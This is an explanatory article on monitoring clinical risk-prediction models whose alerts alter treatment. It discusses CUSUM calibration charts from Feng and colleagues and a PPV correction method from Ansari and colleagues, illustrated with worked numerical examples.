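*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers models that predict what will happen to a patient under standard care. Giving a patient extra anti-nausea drugs can hide whether such a prediction was right, just as giving fluids can for the hypotension alert. Checking the model only on patients who received standard care, whom the paper treats as untreated, raises another problem because the model's predictions influence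 which patients those are.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of nausea for 800 patients and a 60% risk for another 200, and both figures are correct in the first year. An error is nausea in a low-risk patient or no nausea in a high-risk one. Doctors give extra treatment to 20% of the high-risk patients that year. By the second year they trust the model more and give it to 80%.

| Untreated patients only | Year 1 | Year 2, model still correct | Year 2, low-risk patients' true risk now 14% |
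|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Low-risk patients with nausea | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 112 (14%) |
| High-risk patients | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| High-risk patients with nausea | 96 (60%) | 24 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Error rate | 15.0% | 11.4% | 15.2% |

If the model stays correct, its error rate falls from 15.0% to 11.4% only because doctors have removed most of the hard cases from the sample. If the model has drifted, the error rate barely moves, and a team watching it would conclude that nothing had changed. A loss of trust would raise the error rate, because more high-risk patients would go untreated. When Feng and colleagues simulated a change in trust after the 200th patient, a CUSUM chart of the plain error rate produced far more false alarms than intended.

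The rates within each risk level are more reliable. In the table, 60% of untreated high-risk patients have nausea whether doctors leave 160 or 40 of them untreated, and the rate among low-risk patients changes only when their true risk does. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring calibration at each level of predicted risk or, for a model that outputs only yes or no, its positive and negative predictive values.

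The alternative is to weight each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability of going untreated. In the second year, each untreated high-risk patient would count five times, so 40 patients would again represent 200. This restores the correct error rate, but the team must know the treatment probabilities, which change as doctors' trust changes.

### When monitoring can ignore treatment

Rates within a risk level are safe to use only if the untreated patients at that level resemble the treated ones, or differ from them in a stable way. Feng and colleagues express this as two conditions and prove that either is enough. Let *f*(*X*) be the predicted risk for a patient with characteristics *X*. Let *A* be 1 if the patient gets extra treatment and 0 otherwise, and let *Y*(0) be the outcome the patient would have under standard care. Both conditions also take account of all data from earlier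 patients, but the formulas below omit this data.

**Conditional exchangeability** requires treatment to be independent of the untreated outcome among patients with the same predicted risk:

*Y*(0) ⊥ *A* | *f*(*X*)

This condition holds if doctors decide on treatment from the predicted risk alone, or from that risk and things unrelated to nausea, such as which drugs are in stock. It fails if they also ask about motion sickness, which is not an input to the model, and treat the patients who report it. If the answers are in the record, the team can monitor patients with and without motion sickness separately, and the condition then has to hold only within each group.

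**Time-constant selection bias** allows doctors to use information that nobody recorded, provided that the resulting gap between all patients and the untreated ones stays the same:

E[*Y*(0) | *f*(*X*) = *q*] − E[*Y* | *f*(*X*) = *q*, *A* = 0] = *h*(*q*) at all times

Here E is an average and *h*(*q*) is the gap at predicted risk *q*. Suppose 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% would have nausea under standard care, but only 24% of the untreated ones do because doctors treated the patients most likely to be sick. If the standard-care rate later rises to 38% and the gap is still 6 points, the untreated rate rises to 32%. Both untreated rates underestimate the standard-care rate, but monitoring relies only on the 8-point increase, which is correct.

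The treatment rate may change under this condition. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a doctor first picks out some patients using an unrecorded factor and always treats them, and the model's prediction can only add patients to the treated group. If the unrecorded factor stays equally common and its effect on risk stays constant, the gap can stay the same even as the doctor comes to trust the model more.

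The gap is likely to change if doctors start to rely more on the unrecorded factor. In the example, if the gap widened to 12 points as the true risk rose to 38%, the untreated rate would be 26%, and the chart would show an increase of 2 points instead of 8. Feng and colleagues simulated a change of this kind designed to hide drift. When the change began at the same time as the drift, the chart's chance of detecting the drift (its power) fell by 30%.

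They consider that timing unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a shared cause could produce the same timing without anyone knowing, and COVID-19 changed both patients and hospital practice within the same few weeks.

### The score-based CUSUM

The ordinary CUSUM chart in the first table assumes that the hospital knows how many cases to expect and that the mix of patients stays similar from week to week. Feng and colleagues designed a version that needs neither assumption. Its "score", in the statistical sense, measures how strongly one patient's outcome suggests that the calibration curve has changed.

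The team starts with a baseline group of patients and assumes no drift occurred during their care. It uses this group to estimate how often untreated patients at each level of predicted risk have nausea. Because the chart measures departures from this estimate, it will not raise an alarm for a model that was badly calibrated at the start and stays equally bad.

For each new untreated patient, the team subtracts the expected risk from the outcome. A patient with an expected risk of 40% adds 0.6 if nausea occurs and −0.4 if it does not. The expected risk comes only from earlier patients, because including the patient's own outcome would pull the expected risk towards that outcome and understate the difference.

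Nobody knows when drift might have begun, so the team tries every possible starting point and keeps the largest sum. Suppose four patients have expected risks of 20%, 40%, 10% and 30%, and the second and fourth have nausea. The differences are −0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.7. Counting from the first patient, they add up to 1.0, and counting from the second they add up to 1.2, which is the largest total. In the version based on logistic regression, the full statistic is:

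*C*(*t*) = max over *s* of ‖ Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *Z*ᵢ ‖, summing over patients *i* from *s* to *t*

where *p*ᵢ is the expected risk and *Z*ᵢ contains the predicted risk along with any other variables the team wants to take into account. Multiplying by the predicted risk helps to detect changes that affect mainly high-risk patients. The bars mean that the sizes of the separate sums are added together, so increases and decreases in risk both count.

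Resampling sets the chart's limits. A computer keeps the actual sequence of untreated patients and their predicted risks but redraws every outcome at random, as if the calibration curve had never changed. It runs the chart on many histories simulated this way. If the team accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period and spreads that risk evenly, 50 of 1,000 simulated histories should have crossed the limit by a quarter of the way through.

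This step allows for changes in treatment habits. If doctors begin to treat most high-risk patients, the untreated group shifts towards low risk, and the invented histories shift with it. Feng and colleagues tested this by changing the treatment rule halfway through simulations that contained no drift. The chart raised too many false alarms with small baseline groups, but the false alarm rate settled at the intended 10% with larger ones. Under the stated conditions, a change in who gets treated does not by itself set off the chart.

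### Trust that changes, and trust that hides drift

Feng and colleagues built their method around the example of TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. They cite research in which clinicians' use of its alerts depended on their previous experience with it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States, where the system had been running for at least six months when the interviews began.

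None of them fully understood the model, but this did not seem to bother them. They came to trust it after watching how it behaved with different patients, or because a colleague or head of department recommended it. Some said trial evidence would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, and others said it would take dismissing an alert on a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Some worried about colleagues who "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

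Treatment rates could therefore change slowly as staff gain experience, or within days if a department head endorses the tool, while the model stays the same. The interviews show how trust forms, but they did not measure it over time. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Such high use suggests that many outcomes recorded after an alert will reflect a decision the alert influenced.

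Feng and colleagues simulated doctors with three levels of trust in the model to find out how trust affects monitoring. A doctor's odds of treating a patient equal the predicted odds of the event raised to a power of 0.01, 1 or 6, where a higher power represents more trust. The table gives the share of patients who would be treated at each level.

| Predicted risk | Low trust (0.01) | Medium trust (1) | High trust (6) |
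|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 99.98% |

In these simulations, the model's calibration deteriorated most among the patients with the highest predicted risk, and the alarm came later when trust was higher. The bottom row shows why. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 80%, about 500 go untreated at low trust, 200 at medium trust and fewer than one at high trust. At high trust, the untreated outcomes that would reveal the drift hardly ever occur, so no analysis of untreated patients can recover that evidence.

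The score-based chart detected drift more often than the other charts at low and medium trust. At high trust it did about as well as a Bayesian chart, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened. The chart that used inverse probability weights had no power at high trust, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true treatment probabilities, which a real hospital would not have. An untreated patient with a predicted risk of 80% would count about 4,100 times in that chart, so a single outcome could outweigh all the others.

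Doctors' trust in the model does not always delay detection. When the simulated drift affected patients with very low predicted risks as much as those with very high ones, the alarm came at about the same time at every level of trust. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*. Doctors who trust the model leave more low-risk patients untreated, and in this case the drift also shows up in those patients.

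A hospital should therefore ask where drift is most likely before relying on data from untreated patients. If high-risk patients are the concern and doctors treat nearly all of them, the hospital needs other data. The earlier version mentions withholding the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients where this is ethical, and training staff not to rely on the model too heavily. Training could help the monitoring as well as the patients, because when doctors sometimes disagree with the model, the outcomes can be used to test it.

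### The nausea predictor

Nausea and vomiting are among the most common side effects of anaesthesia, and anaesthetists use risk calculators to decide who needs preventive drugs. Feng and colleagues tested their chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on patients from January 2018 to May 2019. Its inputs included sex, smoking status, age, blood tests and anaesthetists' standard rating of how ill a patient is.

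The researchers locked the model, used the next 200 patients as the baseline and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. A patient counted as treated after receiving at least two drugs from a list of five. They assumed conditional exchangeability given the predicted risk, and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period.

The score-based and Bayesian charts both raised alarms in late 2020. According to the earlier version, both statistics had begun to climb in May 2020, so the alarms seem to have come about six months after the change. Their agreement adds little confidence because both charts used the same patients. One in five monitoring periods would produce an alarm without any drift, but a false alarm is less likely here because the change coincided with the pandemic.

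The study replayed old records, and no anaesthetist saw the model's predictions. Growing trust in the model therefore cannot have caused the alarm. Conditional exchangeability is also harder to accept, because anaesthetists with no predicted risk to go on must have chosen treatments from their own knowledge of the patient, some of which the model lacked.

How much this matters depends on how well the predicted risk reflects a patient's tendency to nausea, and it seems to have reflected it poorly. The paper gives no AUROC for the locked model, but the AUROC of a version that the researchers kept retraining went only from 0.54 to 0.59, which is close to chance. Two patients with the same predicted risk could therefore differ widely in their true risk, and an experienced anaesthetist might know which patient was at higher risk. Assuming time-constant selection bias would not fix the analysis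 as it was run, because the researchers measured changes in log-odds and that assumption covers only changes in the risk itself.

### Retraining under a chart

The retrained version was updated after every 10 patients, and its chart raised no alarm. Feng and colleagues present this as an example of how a hospital can keep retraining a model while using a chart to check that it stays calibrated. Their simulations support the general idea. When the population did not change, charts on continually retrained models raised alarms in at most 20% of runs. The rate was about 10%, as intended, when the charts measured changes in risk instead of log-odds.

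After a small shift in the population, retraining often recalibrated the model before the chart had enough evidence for an alarm, and the earlier version reports that fewer than half the runs produced one. After a large shift, the alarm usually came first, because the chart needed few patients to detect the problem while retraining needed many to fix it.

However, the comparison in the nausea study is weaker than it looks. In the earlier version, the researchers set aside 40% of patients for retraining and 60% for monitoring, so the baseline of 200 patients took longer to collect, from July 2019 until monitoring began in October 2020. It therefore included May 2020, when the locked model seems to have started to drift, and the chart measured changes against a period that already included part of the pandemic.

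A locked model monitored from October 2020 with the same baseline might also have raised no alarm. The study did not report that test, so its results don't show whether retraining explains the absence of alarms, or to what extent. The AUROC did improve, to 0.59 in the published version and 0.63 in the earlier one, but both values still indicate poor ranking.

Retraining also removes evidence of why a model drifted. If anaesthetists change their prescribing, retraining fits the model to the new nausea rates and restores its calibration, as it would for any other cause of drift. The hospital then has a working model but may never learn that practice changed. Keeping a locked copy of the old model running in silent mode would preserve that evidence with little extra effort.

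### Three explanations for one alarm

Feng and colleagues offer three possible causes for the locked model's drift, without trying to choose between them: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and coronavirus infection had affected many patients' health. The first is a change in user behaviour, and its inclusion is surprising because the method is meant to ignore changes in treatment.

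It ignores only one kind of change, in which doctors treat more or fewer patients at a given predicted risk without choosing them by anything else that affects nausea. A new policy could still set off the chart in at least two ways.

A change in how doctors select patients for treatment can raise an alarm even when the model has not drifted. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted nausea risk of 30%. Forty have a history of motion sickness and a true risk of 45%, and the other 60 have no such history and a true risk of 20%. At first, anaesthetists treat half of each group, and 30% of the untreated patients have nausea. Then the department tells them to treat everyone with a history of motion sickness and nobody else. The rate among untreated patients falls to 20%, and the chart will eventually raise an alarm, although no patient's risk under standard care has changed. Retraining the model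 on untreated patients would make it underestimate the risk for patients with a history of motion sickness.

The other is a change in standard care. The five drugs on the study's list were propofol infusion, metoclopramide, aprepitant, scopolamine patches and haloperidol. The list omits ondansetron and dexamethasone, which anaesthetists commonly use for the same purpose, so a patient could receive both and still count as untreated. If the department began to give everyone dexamethasone and this cut nausea by a quarter, patients with a predicted risk of 30% would have nausea 22.5% of the time. The model would have drifted, because its predictions would no longer match outcomes under standard care, but the cause would be a change in the anaesthetists' practice, not in the patients. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear line between treated and untreated patients,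 and say that future work should allow for more complex treatments.

The other two explanations also hold only under certain conditions, because a calibration chart does not signal a change in the mix of patients if those with the same predicted risk still have nausea equally often. Postponing some operations but not others would matter only if the type of operation affects nausea in ways the model's inputs miss. The inputs listed in the study do not include the type of operation. A past coronavirus infection would set off the chart only if it changed the risk of nausea beyond what the blood tests and the illness scale already reflected.

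For this stage, the quality-improvement guide by Feng and colleagues recommends a cause-and-effect diagram, with the drop in performance at one end and possible causes grouped on branches, such as changes in the inputs, in the outcome, or in the relation between them. It also suggests that monitoring teams follow hospital announcements to learn of policy changes in advance. A dated list of such changes would have been useful here. A change to the department's drug policy in May 2020 would make the policy a more likely cause of the drift, while a change in September would have come too late to start it.

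The direction of the error would also help identify the cause, because better preventive treatment should leave fewer patients with nausea than the model predicts, whereas an infection that made patients more prone to nausea would leave more. The team could also plot the average number of anti-nausea drugs per patient, counting every drug rather than only the five on the list. Another check would be to repeat the calibration chart for each type of operation. If the drift disappeared within each type, a change in the mix of operations would be the likely cause. With 2,434 patients in the whole study, some of those groups would be too small for a useful chart.

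These checks matter because each cause needs a different remedy. If standard care has improved, nausea has become less common at every level of risk, and lowering all the predictions together may be enough. Schinkel and colleagues suggest correcting the model's intercept in this way when a change in outcome rates has harmed performance. If a new kind of operation is responsible, the model may need an input for it. If anaesthetists have only changed how they select patients for treatment, the model should stay as it is, and the team should add the factor anaesthetists now use, such as motion sickness, to the chart.

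## A Michigan method for models whose alerts prevent the outcome

The chart in the nausea study used only patients who had gone without extra treatment. It could raise an alarm, but it did not estimate how accurate the model still was. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a University of Michigan preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), presents another approach, which keeps every patient in the calculation and adds back the events that treatment prevented.

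One of their examples is a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. Like the fluids given after a hypotension alert, these drugs can make correct predictions look false.

### A useful model that appears to fail

In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, nobody acted on the 100 alerts. If staff instead treat 80 of the alerted patients, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the events those patients would have had, they prevent 30 of the 50 events. If a later surge in admissions means staff can treat only about 27 of the alerted patients, they prevent 10 events.

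| Per 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff prevent 30 events | Strained staff prevent 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerted, event | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Alerted, no event | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Not alerted, event | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Not alerted, no event | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Observed PPV | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Observed sensitivity | 71% | 50% | 67% |
| Rough AUROC | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The model gives every patient the same score in all three columns. When clinicians use its alerts to prevent events, the observed PPV falls by 30 points. When care then gets worse, 20 more patients in every 1,000 have an event, and the observed PPV doubles. A committee that watched only PPV would mistake this rise for a recovery in the model's performance.

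The same effect can hide real drift. If the model's true PPV halved to 25% during the surge, and staff prevented a fifth of the 25 events per 100 alerts, 20 would remain. The observed PPV would be 20%, the same as before the surge.

Ansari and colleagues tested how large the distortion can get, using a published model that predicts deterioration on general wards. From patient records, they identified patients whom the model flagged but nobody had treated. They gave each of these patients a set probability of being relabelled as treated, called the intervention frequency. If a relabelled patient had deteriorated, they erased the event with a second probability, which represented the effectiveness of the treatment. The AUROC fell from 0.86 on the original records to 0.24 as both probabilities approached 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across thresholds, fell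 from 0.36 to 0.00.

An AUROC of 0.24 is far worse than guessing, and the table shows how a good model can score below chance. If staff prevented all 50 events among the alerted patients, the only events left would be the 20 among patients without an alert. Patients who had events would then tend to have lower scores than those who did not, and the rough AUROC would be 0.45. Ansari and colleagues first presented the simulation in a 2025 paper, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*. They warn that a hospital that relied on such figures might update or abandon a model that was working.

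Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy does not solve the problem. Outcomes may fail to improve after deployment because clinicians distrust the alerts or because the treatment does not work. They may also improve because of the season or some other change in practice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that a model's clinical usefulness depends as much on whether clinicians follow it as on how well it performs.

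### Retraining on treated patients

Feng and colleagues cite descriptions of this problem in medicine from as early as 2013. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that successful clinical prediction models will appear to degrade, and warned that refitting them may not always be the best response.

The table suggests why. A model refitted to the middle column will estimate a 20% risk for patients like the alerted ones, because that is how often they had an event after treatment. If the hospital alerts at a predicted risk of 30%, the refitted model will no longer flag them. Staff will stop treating them, and the 30 events will return. The next refit will put their risk at 50% again, and the alerts will come back.

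Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the three situations they studied, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. In the table, specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

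| Simulated situation | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a mortality model once, after using it | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Hospital builds a mortality model after using a kidney-injury model | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The last two rows matter when explaining an alarm. A mortality model can lose accuracy because a different model on the same ward has begun to prevent kidney injuries, and with them some deaths. This can happen even if the patients arriving at the hospital and the mortality model's own users haven't changed. A monitoring team therefore needs the start date of every other model used for the same patients.

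In the Toronto study of hospital records, retraining helped, but no clinician had seen that model's predictions. Vaid's results also come from a simulation, and their wide ranges show that the damage varies greatly with the circumstances. The researchers recommend that developers simulate their updating plans at each hospital before using them. They also want hospitals to record which patients a prediction affected and when, since most remedies depend on that information. Mount Sinai quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, as saying that the findings mean predictive models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable.

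Lenert and colleagues proposed modelling the outcome and the treatments together. In their reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but considered this remedy insufficient. Clinicians mostly treat patients who are already in danger, so an ordinary regression may associate treatment with bad outcomes. Ansari and colleagues point out that such a model raises a patient's predicted risk just when treatment has lowered the actual risk.

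Sperrin and colleagues argue that the useful prediction is a patient's risk if nobody intervenes. A model that doesn't predict this will rate some high-risk patients as low-risk, because treatment protected similar patients in the past. But as Van Calster and colleagues note, nobody can observe the untreated risk in a treated patient, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions.

### The correction, step by step

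Ansari and colleagues set themselves the easier task of estimating what would have happened to patients under the care the hospital gave before it had the model. The hospital based its decision to deploy on performance figures measured under that same care. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study from New Zealand primary care, draws the same distinction, explaining that a standard model predicts risk under usual care, which already includes some treatment.

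Let *D* be the event as it occurs with the model in use, and *D*₀ the event as it would have occurred without the model. Let *A* be an alert and *Ā* the absence of one. The event rate without the model is made up of two groups of patients:

*P*(*D*₀) = *P*(*D*₀|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*D*₀|*Ā*) × *P*(*Ā*)

The hospital wants to know *P*(*D*₀|*A*), the true PPV. It can get *P*(*A*) and *P*(*Ā*) by counting alerts. If the model influences care only through alerts, patients without an alert get the same care as before, so their observed event rate *P*(*D*|*Ā*) equals *P*(*D*₀|*Ā*). The hospital then needs only *P*(*D*₀) to calculate the true PPV.

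The next step is to define the causal effect of the model on the event rate:

*CE* = *P*(*D*) − *P*(*D*₀)

Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging gives the corrected measures:

corrected PPV = *P*(*D*|*A*) − *CE* / *P*(*A*)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − *P*(*D*|*Ā*) × *P*(*Ā*) / (*P*(*D*) − *CE*)

In the middle column of the table, 40 of 1,000 patients have an event, compared with 70 when nobody acts on the alerts. The model's effect is therefore 0.04 − 0.07 = −0.03. The alert rate is 0.10, so the corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50, which is the true value. The 20 events among patients without an alert are 0.02 of all patients, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.07, or 71%.

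Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the event, needs no correction under the same assumption. It is 880 out of 900, or 97.8%, in all three columns, because treating alerted patients does not change what happens to the others. The event rate among unalerted patients is therefore a useful signal. If the model began to miss 40 events instead of 20, this rate would double from 2.2% to 4.4%, however well staff treated the alerted patients.

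In the readmission study, Feng and colleagues concluded that the observed NPV is biased upwards. Their result concerns a different quantity from Ansari and colleagues' result. They wanted to know how often predictions would be right if every patient received one particular treatment, but the patients who receive it are not typical. Ansari and colleagues compare outcomes with those under earlier care, whatever treatments it included.

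A hospital could set *P*(*D*₀) to the event rate from before deployment, 7% in this example. That would make the correction easy, but it would be right only if patients, treatments and clinicians' habits had all stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues say this is rarely true, and a hospital looking for drift has particular reason to doubt it.

They estimate the effect of the model from treatments instead. Some patients would receive treatment with or without the model, and others would receive none in either case. If the model affects outcomes only through treatment, neither group contributes to *CE*. Only patients whose treatment changes because of the model contribute, and nobody can tell exactly who they are. But the terms that depend on their identity cancel out, which leaves:

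*CE* = (effect on patients treated after deployment × treatment rate after) − (effect on patients treated before deployment × treatment rate before)

Suppose staff used to treat 20 of every 1,000 patients, and treatment lowered those patients' risk by 25 percentage points on average, preventing 5 events. After deployment, they treat 100 of every 1,000 and lower those patients' risk by 35 points on average, preventing 35 events. The model therefore prevents 30 more events per 1,000 patients, and the formula gives the same effect: −0.35 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = −0.03.

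The average effect grew even though the treatment stayed the same, because the alerts directed it to patients with more risk to remove. If the hospital had applied the old average of 25 points to all 80 additional treatments, it would have estimated *CE* at −0.02 and the PPV at 40%. The hospital therefore has to estimate how the effect varies with patients' characteristics. Ansari and colleagues suggest doing this from records, using a causal diagram to choose which characteristics to adjust for. They expect that a hospital can often make this estimate once and reuse it.

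Unlike the observed PPV, the calculation can separate changes in the model from changes in how clinicians respond to it. When strained staff treat 47 patients per 1,000 instead of 100, the drop appears directly in the treatment rate. *CE* shrinks to −0.01, and the corrected PPV is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The hospital can see that the change came from the clinicians' response rather than the model.

### Four scenarios, none with drift

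Ansari and colleagues tested the equations in four simulated settings of increasing complexity.

| Scenario | Who receives treatment after deployment |
|---|---|
| A | Some alerted patients get a treatment that did not exist before |
| B | Alerts add patients to those who already got an existing treatment |
| C | As in B, but some patients who used to get the treatment no longer do |
| D | As in C, but something else, such as a new laboratory test, also prompts treatment |

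Each simulation had a million patients and 100 clinicians, who differed in how readily they used the alerts. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, giving the alerts more influence over treatment each time. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the observed PPV about 65% below. These are relative errors, so a true PPV of 50% would appear as 17.5%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios.

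In scenario D, the observed PPV was wrong even when the alerts had no influence, because the new test was already preventing events. The test also lowers the event rate among patients without an alert, so Ansari and colleagues replace that rate with the rate from before deployment.

This substitution can conceal drift. Suppose that 70 patients in 1,000 would have an event without the model, both before and after a change in the disease, but the alerts cover 50 of them before the change and only 30 after it. The true PPV is then 30% and the true sensitivity 43%. The formula for scenario D subtracts the old count of 20 missed events from the 70 to get 50, so it still gives the earlier PPV of 50% and sensitivity of 71%. The formula for the simpler scenarios uses the current count of 40 missed events and gives the correct PPV of 30%, but it fails if something else has changed those patients'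 treatment.

The simulations could not reveal this weakness because the model never drifted in any of them. They show that the correction removes the distortion caused by treatment when accuracy is constant, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy, which is what a hospital would need it to do.

Ansari and colleagues correct the AUROC and the precision-recall curve by repeating the calculation at every possible threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve was the least stable result, which they attribute to the formula dividing by a very small number of alerts at high thresholds. They suggest capping the estimates there.

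Even with unlimited data, the formula can overestimate PPV at thresholds above the one in use. Suppose 50 of the 100 alerted patients would have an event without treatment, and 30 of those 50 are among the 50 highest-scoring patients. A stricter threshold that selected only the top 50 would have a true PPV of 60%. Staff treat all alerted patients alike and prevent 18 of these 30 events and 12 of the other 20. The formula assigns all 30 prevented events to the top 50 patients and returns a PPV of 84%. A hospital considering a higher threshold would need to work out how many events treatment prevented at each level of risk. Thresholds at or below the one in use don't have this problem.

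### Assumptions on an ordinary ward

As in the readmission study, the correction requires records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Suppose doctors tend to treat patients who look worse than their charts suggest. Treated patients then do worse than untreated patients with similar charts, and the treatment seems less effective than it is. Ansari and colleagues show that, if this bias is the same before and after deployment, the size of the error in PPV is:

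error = bias in the treatment's effect × additional treatments / alerts

If the bias is 10 percentage points and there are 80 additional treatments and 100 alerts, the error is 8 points, and the hospital would estimate a PPV of 42% instead of 50%. The simulations did not test the effect of such a bias, because they included no hidden factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

Ansari and colleagues expect the error to be close to zero when capacity limits treatment. If intensive care is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do. But this result depends on the bias staying constant, and a model that changes who gets a bed may well change the bias too. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients get a bed in both periods, and the bias falls from 10 points to 4 as doctors rely more on the recorded data behind the alerts. The estimated PPV would then be 3 points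 too high.

Trial results could replace estimates from records, but *Making predictions under interventions* cautions that trials may not have tested the exact treatment in question, and that results from tightly controlled trials may not carry over to everyday care.

The assumption that the model affects care only through its alerts fails wherever the lack of an alert reassures clinicians. Suppose doctors don't treat some patients they would once have treated, because there was no alert, and 5 more events per 1,000 occur as a result. Those events look like cases the model missed. The corrected PPV is then 45% instead of 50%, and the corrected sensitivity is 64% instead of 71%. In scenarios C and D, the simulated clinicians treated patients less often when there was no alert, and the corrected figures still followed the true ones. The error might be larger on a ward where clinicians rely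 more on alerts.

Clinicians may also see the score itself and respond to it even when it is below the alert threshold. Van Calster and colleagues add that staff may measure a model's inputs more carefully once it is introduced. Better measurement is good for patients, but it can distort the predictions of a model trained on less careful records. If it also changes how staff treat patients who trigger no alert, some of the model's effect on care does not come through its alerts.

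The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay. This excludes many early-warning tools in their usual form, including the Epic Sepsis Model, which rescores patients throughout their stay. A hospital could reduce each stay to whether the model ever alerted, but the equations don't account for how treatment after the first alert changes the patient's later measurements and scores. The method is better suited to tools that run once, such as a readmission score at discharge.

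### Assumptions in a pandemic

The limit on the number of predictions comes from the tool's design, so a pandemic would not affect it. The assumption of a constant treatment effect is the most likely to fail. A hospital that responds to sepsis alerts with antibiotics will prevent fewer deaths when many of the alerted patients have a viral infection.

Suppose staff still treat 80 additional patients, but treatment prevents 10 events instead of 30. The observed PPV rises to 40%. The hospital, still using the old estimate of the effect, adds back 30 events and gets a corrected PPV of 70%, although the true value is still 50%. If the true PPV has instead halved to 25% and treatment prevents 5 of those 25 events, the hospital observes a PPV of 20% and corrects it to 50%, so the corrected figure doesn't show the drift.

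Overworked staff can cause the same error without any change in the disease. The correction works if they treat fewer patients, because the treatment rate falls, but it fails if they treat the same number several hours later, because the rate stays level while the benefit shrinks. A hospital therefore needs to record when treatment began as well as whether it happened.

Ansari and colleagues say that basic monitoring can check whether the effect is constant, since the alerts do not alter it. But the check compares treated and untreated patients of similar risk, and collecting enough of them takes time, whereas the disturbance in April 2020 developed within weeks. Doctors who ration treatment may also consider things they don't record, such as how breathless a patient looks, so the bias from unrecorded information could change in the same weeks.

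The treatment rate from before deployment also becomes a poor estimate of how often clinicians would treat patients today without the model, because they would treat sicker patients more often anyway. Suppose they would now treat 60 patients per 1,000 without the model, up from 20 before deployment. The calculation then wrongly counts 40 treatments as effects of the model. If each treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, the calculation counts 10 prevented events too many, and the corrected PPV is 10 points higher than it would be against today's usual care.

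A hospital could limit these errors by estimating treatment rates and effects separately for patients with and without COVID-19. But for a new disease, it would have no earlier records from which to estimate either.

### Correction or control chart

Ansari and colleagues raise three objections to the control charts of Feng and colleagues. The chart from the nausea study loses power as clinicians come to trust the model, which is when treatment distorts the observed figures most. They argue that the chart for PPV and NPV from the readmission study covers only treatments that did not exist before the model, as in scenario A. Finally, both charts test whether performance has changed but do not estimate by how much.

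The objection about trust is correct for drift among high-risk patients, but not for drift that affects low-risk patients equally. Feng and colleagues also note that a lack of untreated high-risk patients reduces the chart's power to detect drift without raising its false-alarm rate.

The correction is still limited by the shortage of untreated patients. If doctors treat nearly everyone with an alert, too few comparable untreated patients remain to re-estimate the treatment's effect, and the hospital has to rely on its old estimate. If that estimate is out of date, the corrected PPV will be wrong but still look precise, and the hospital will have no warning of the error.

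The objection about existing treatments seems too strong. Feng and colleagues allow doctors to book a follow-up visit for reasons unrelated to the model, and nothing in their equations requires the visit to be a new service. Their chart checks predictions of what would happen with a visit and without one, but it does not compare outcomes with those expected under the care patients received before deployment, when some had visits and others did not. A hospital that wants that comparison still needs something like the Michigan method.

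The charts don't estimate how bad a model has become, which is a limitation because a committee needs to know this when deciding whether to switch it off. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of interpretability in return for faster detection. They compared three things that a chart could track: overall PPV and NPV, the same measures within subgroups, and whether the predicted risks in any subgroup were more extreme than the true ones. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. It also needs no preliminary study of how doctors choose treatments. But it does not correspond to a standard performance measure, and an alarm may come from one very small subgroup or from a model that was poorly calibrated to begin with.

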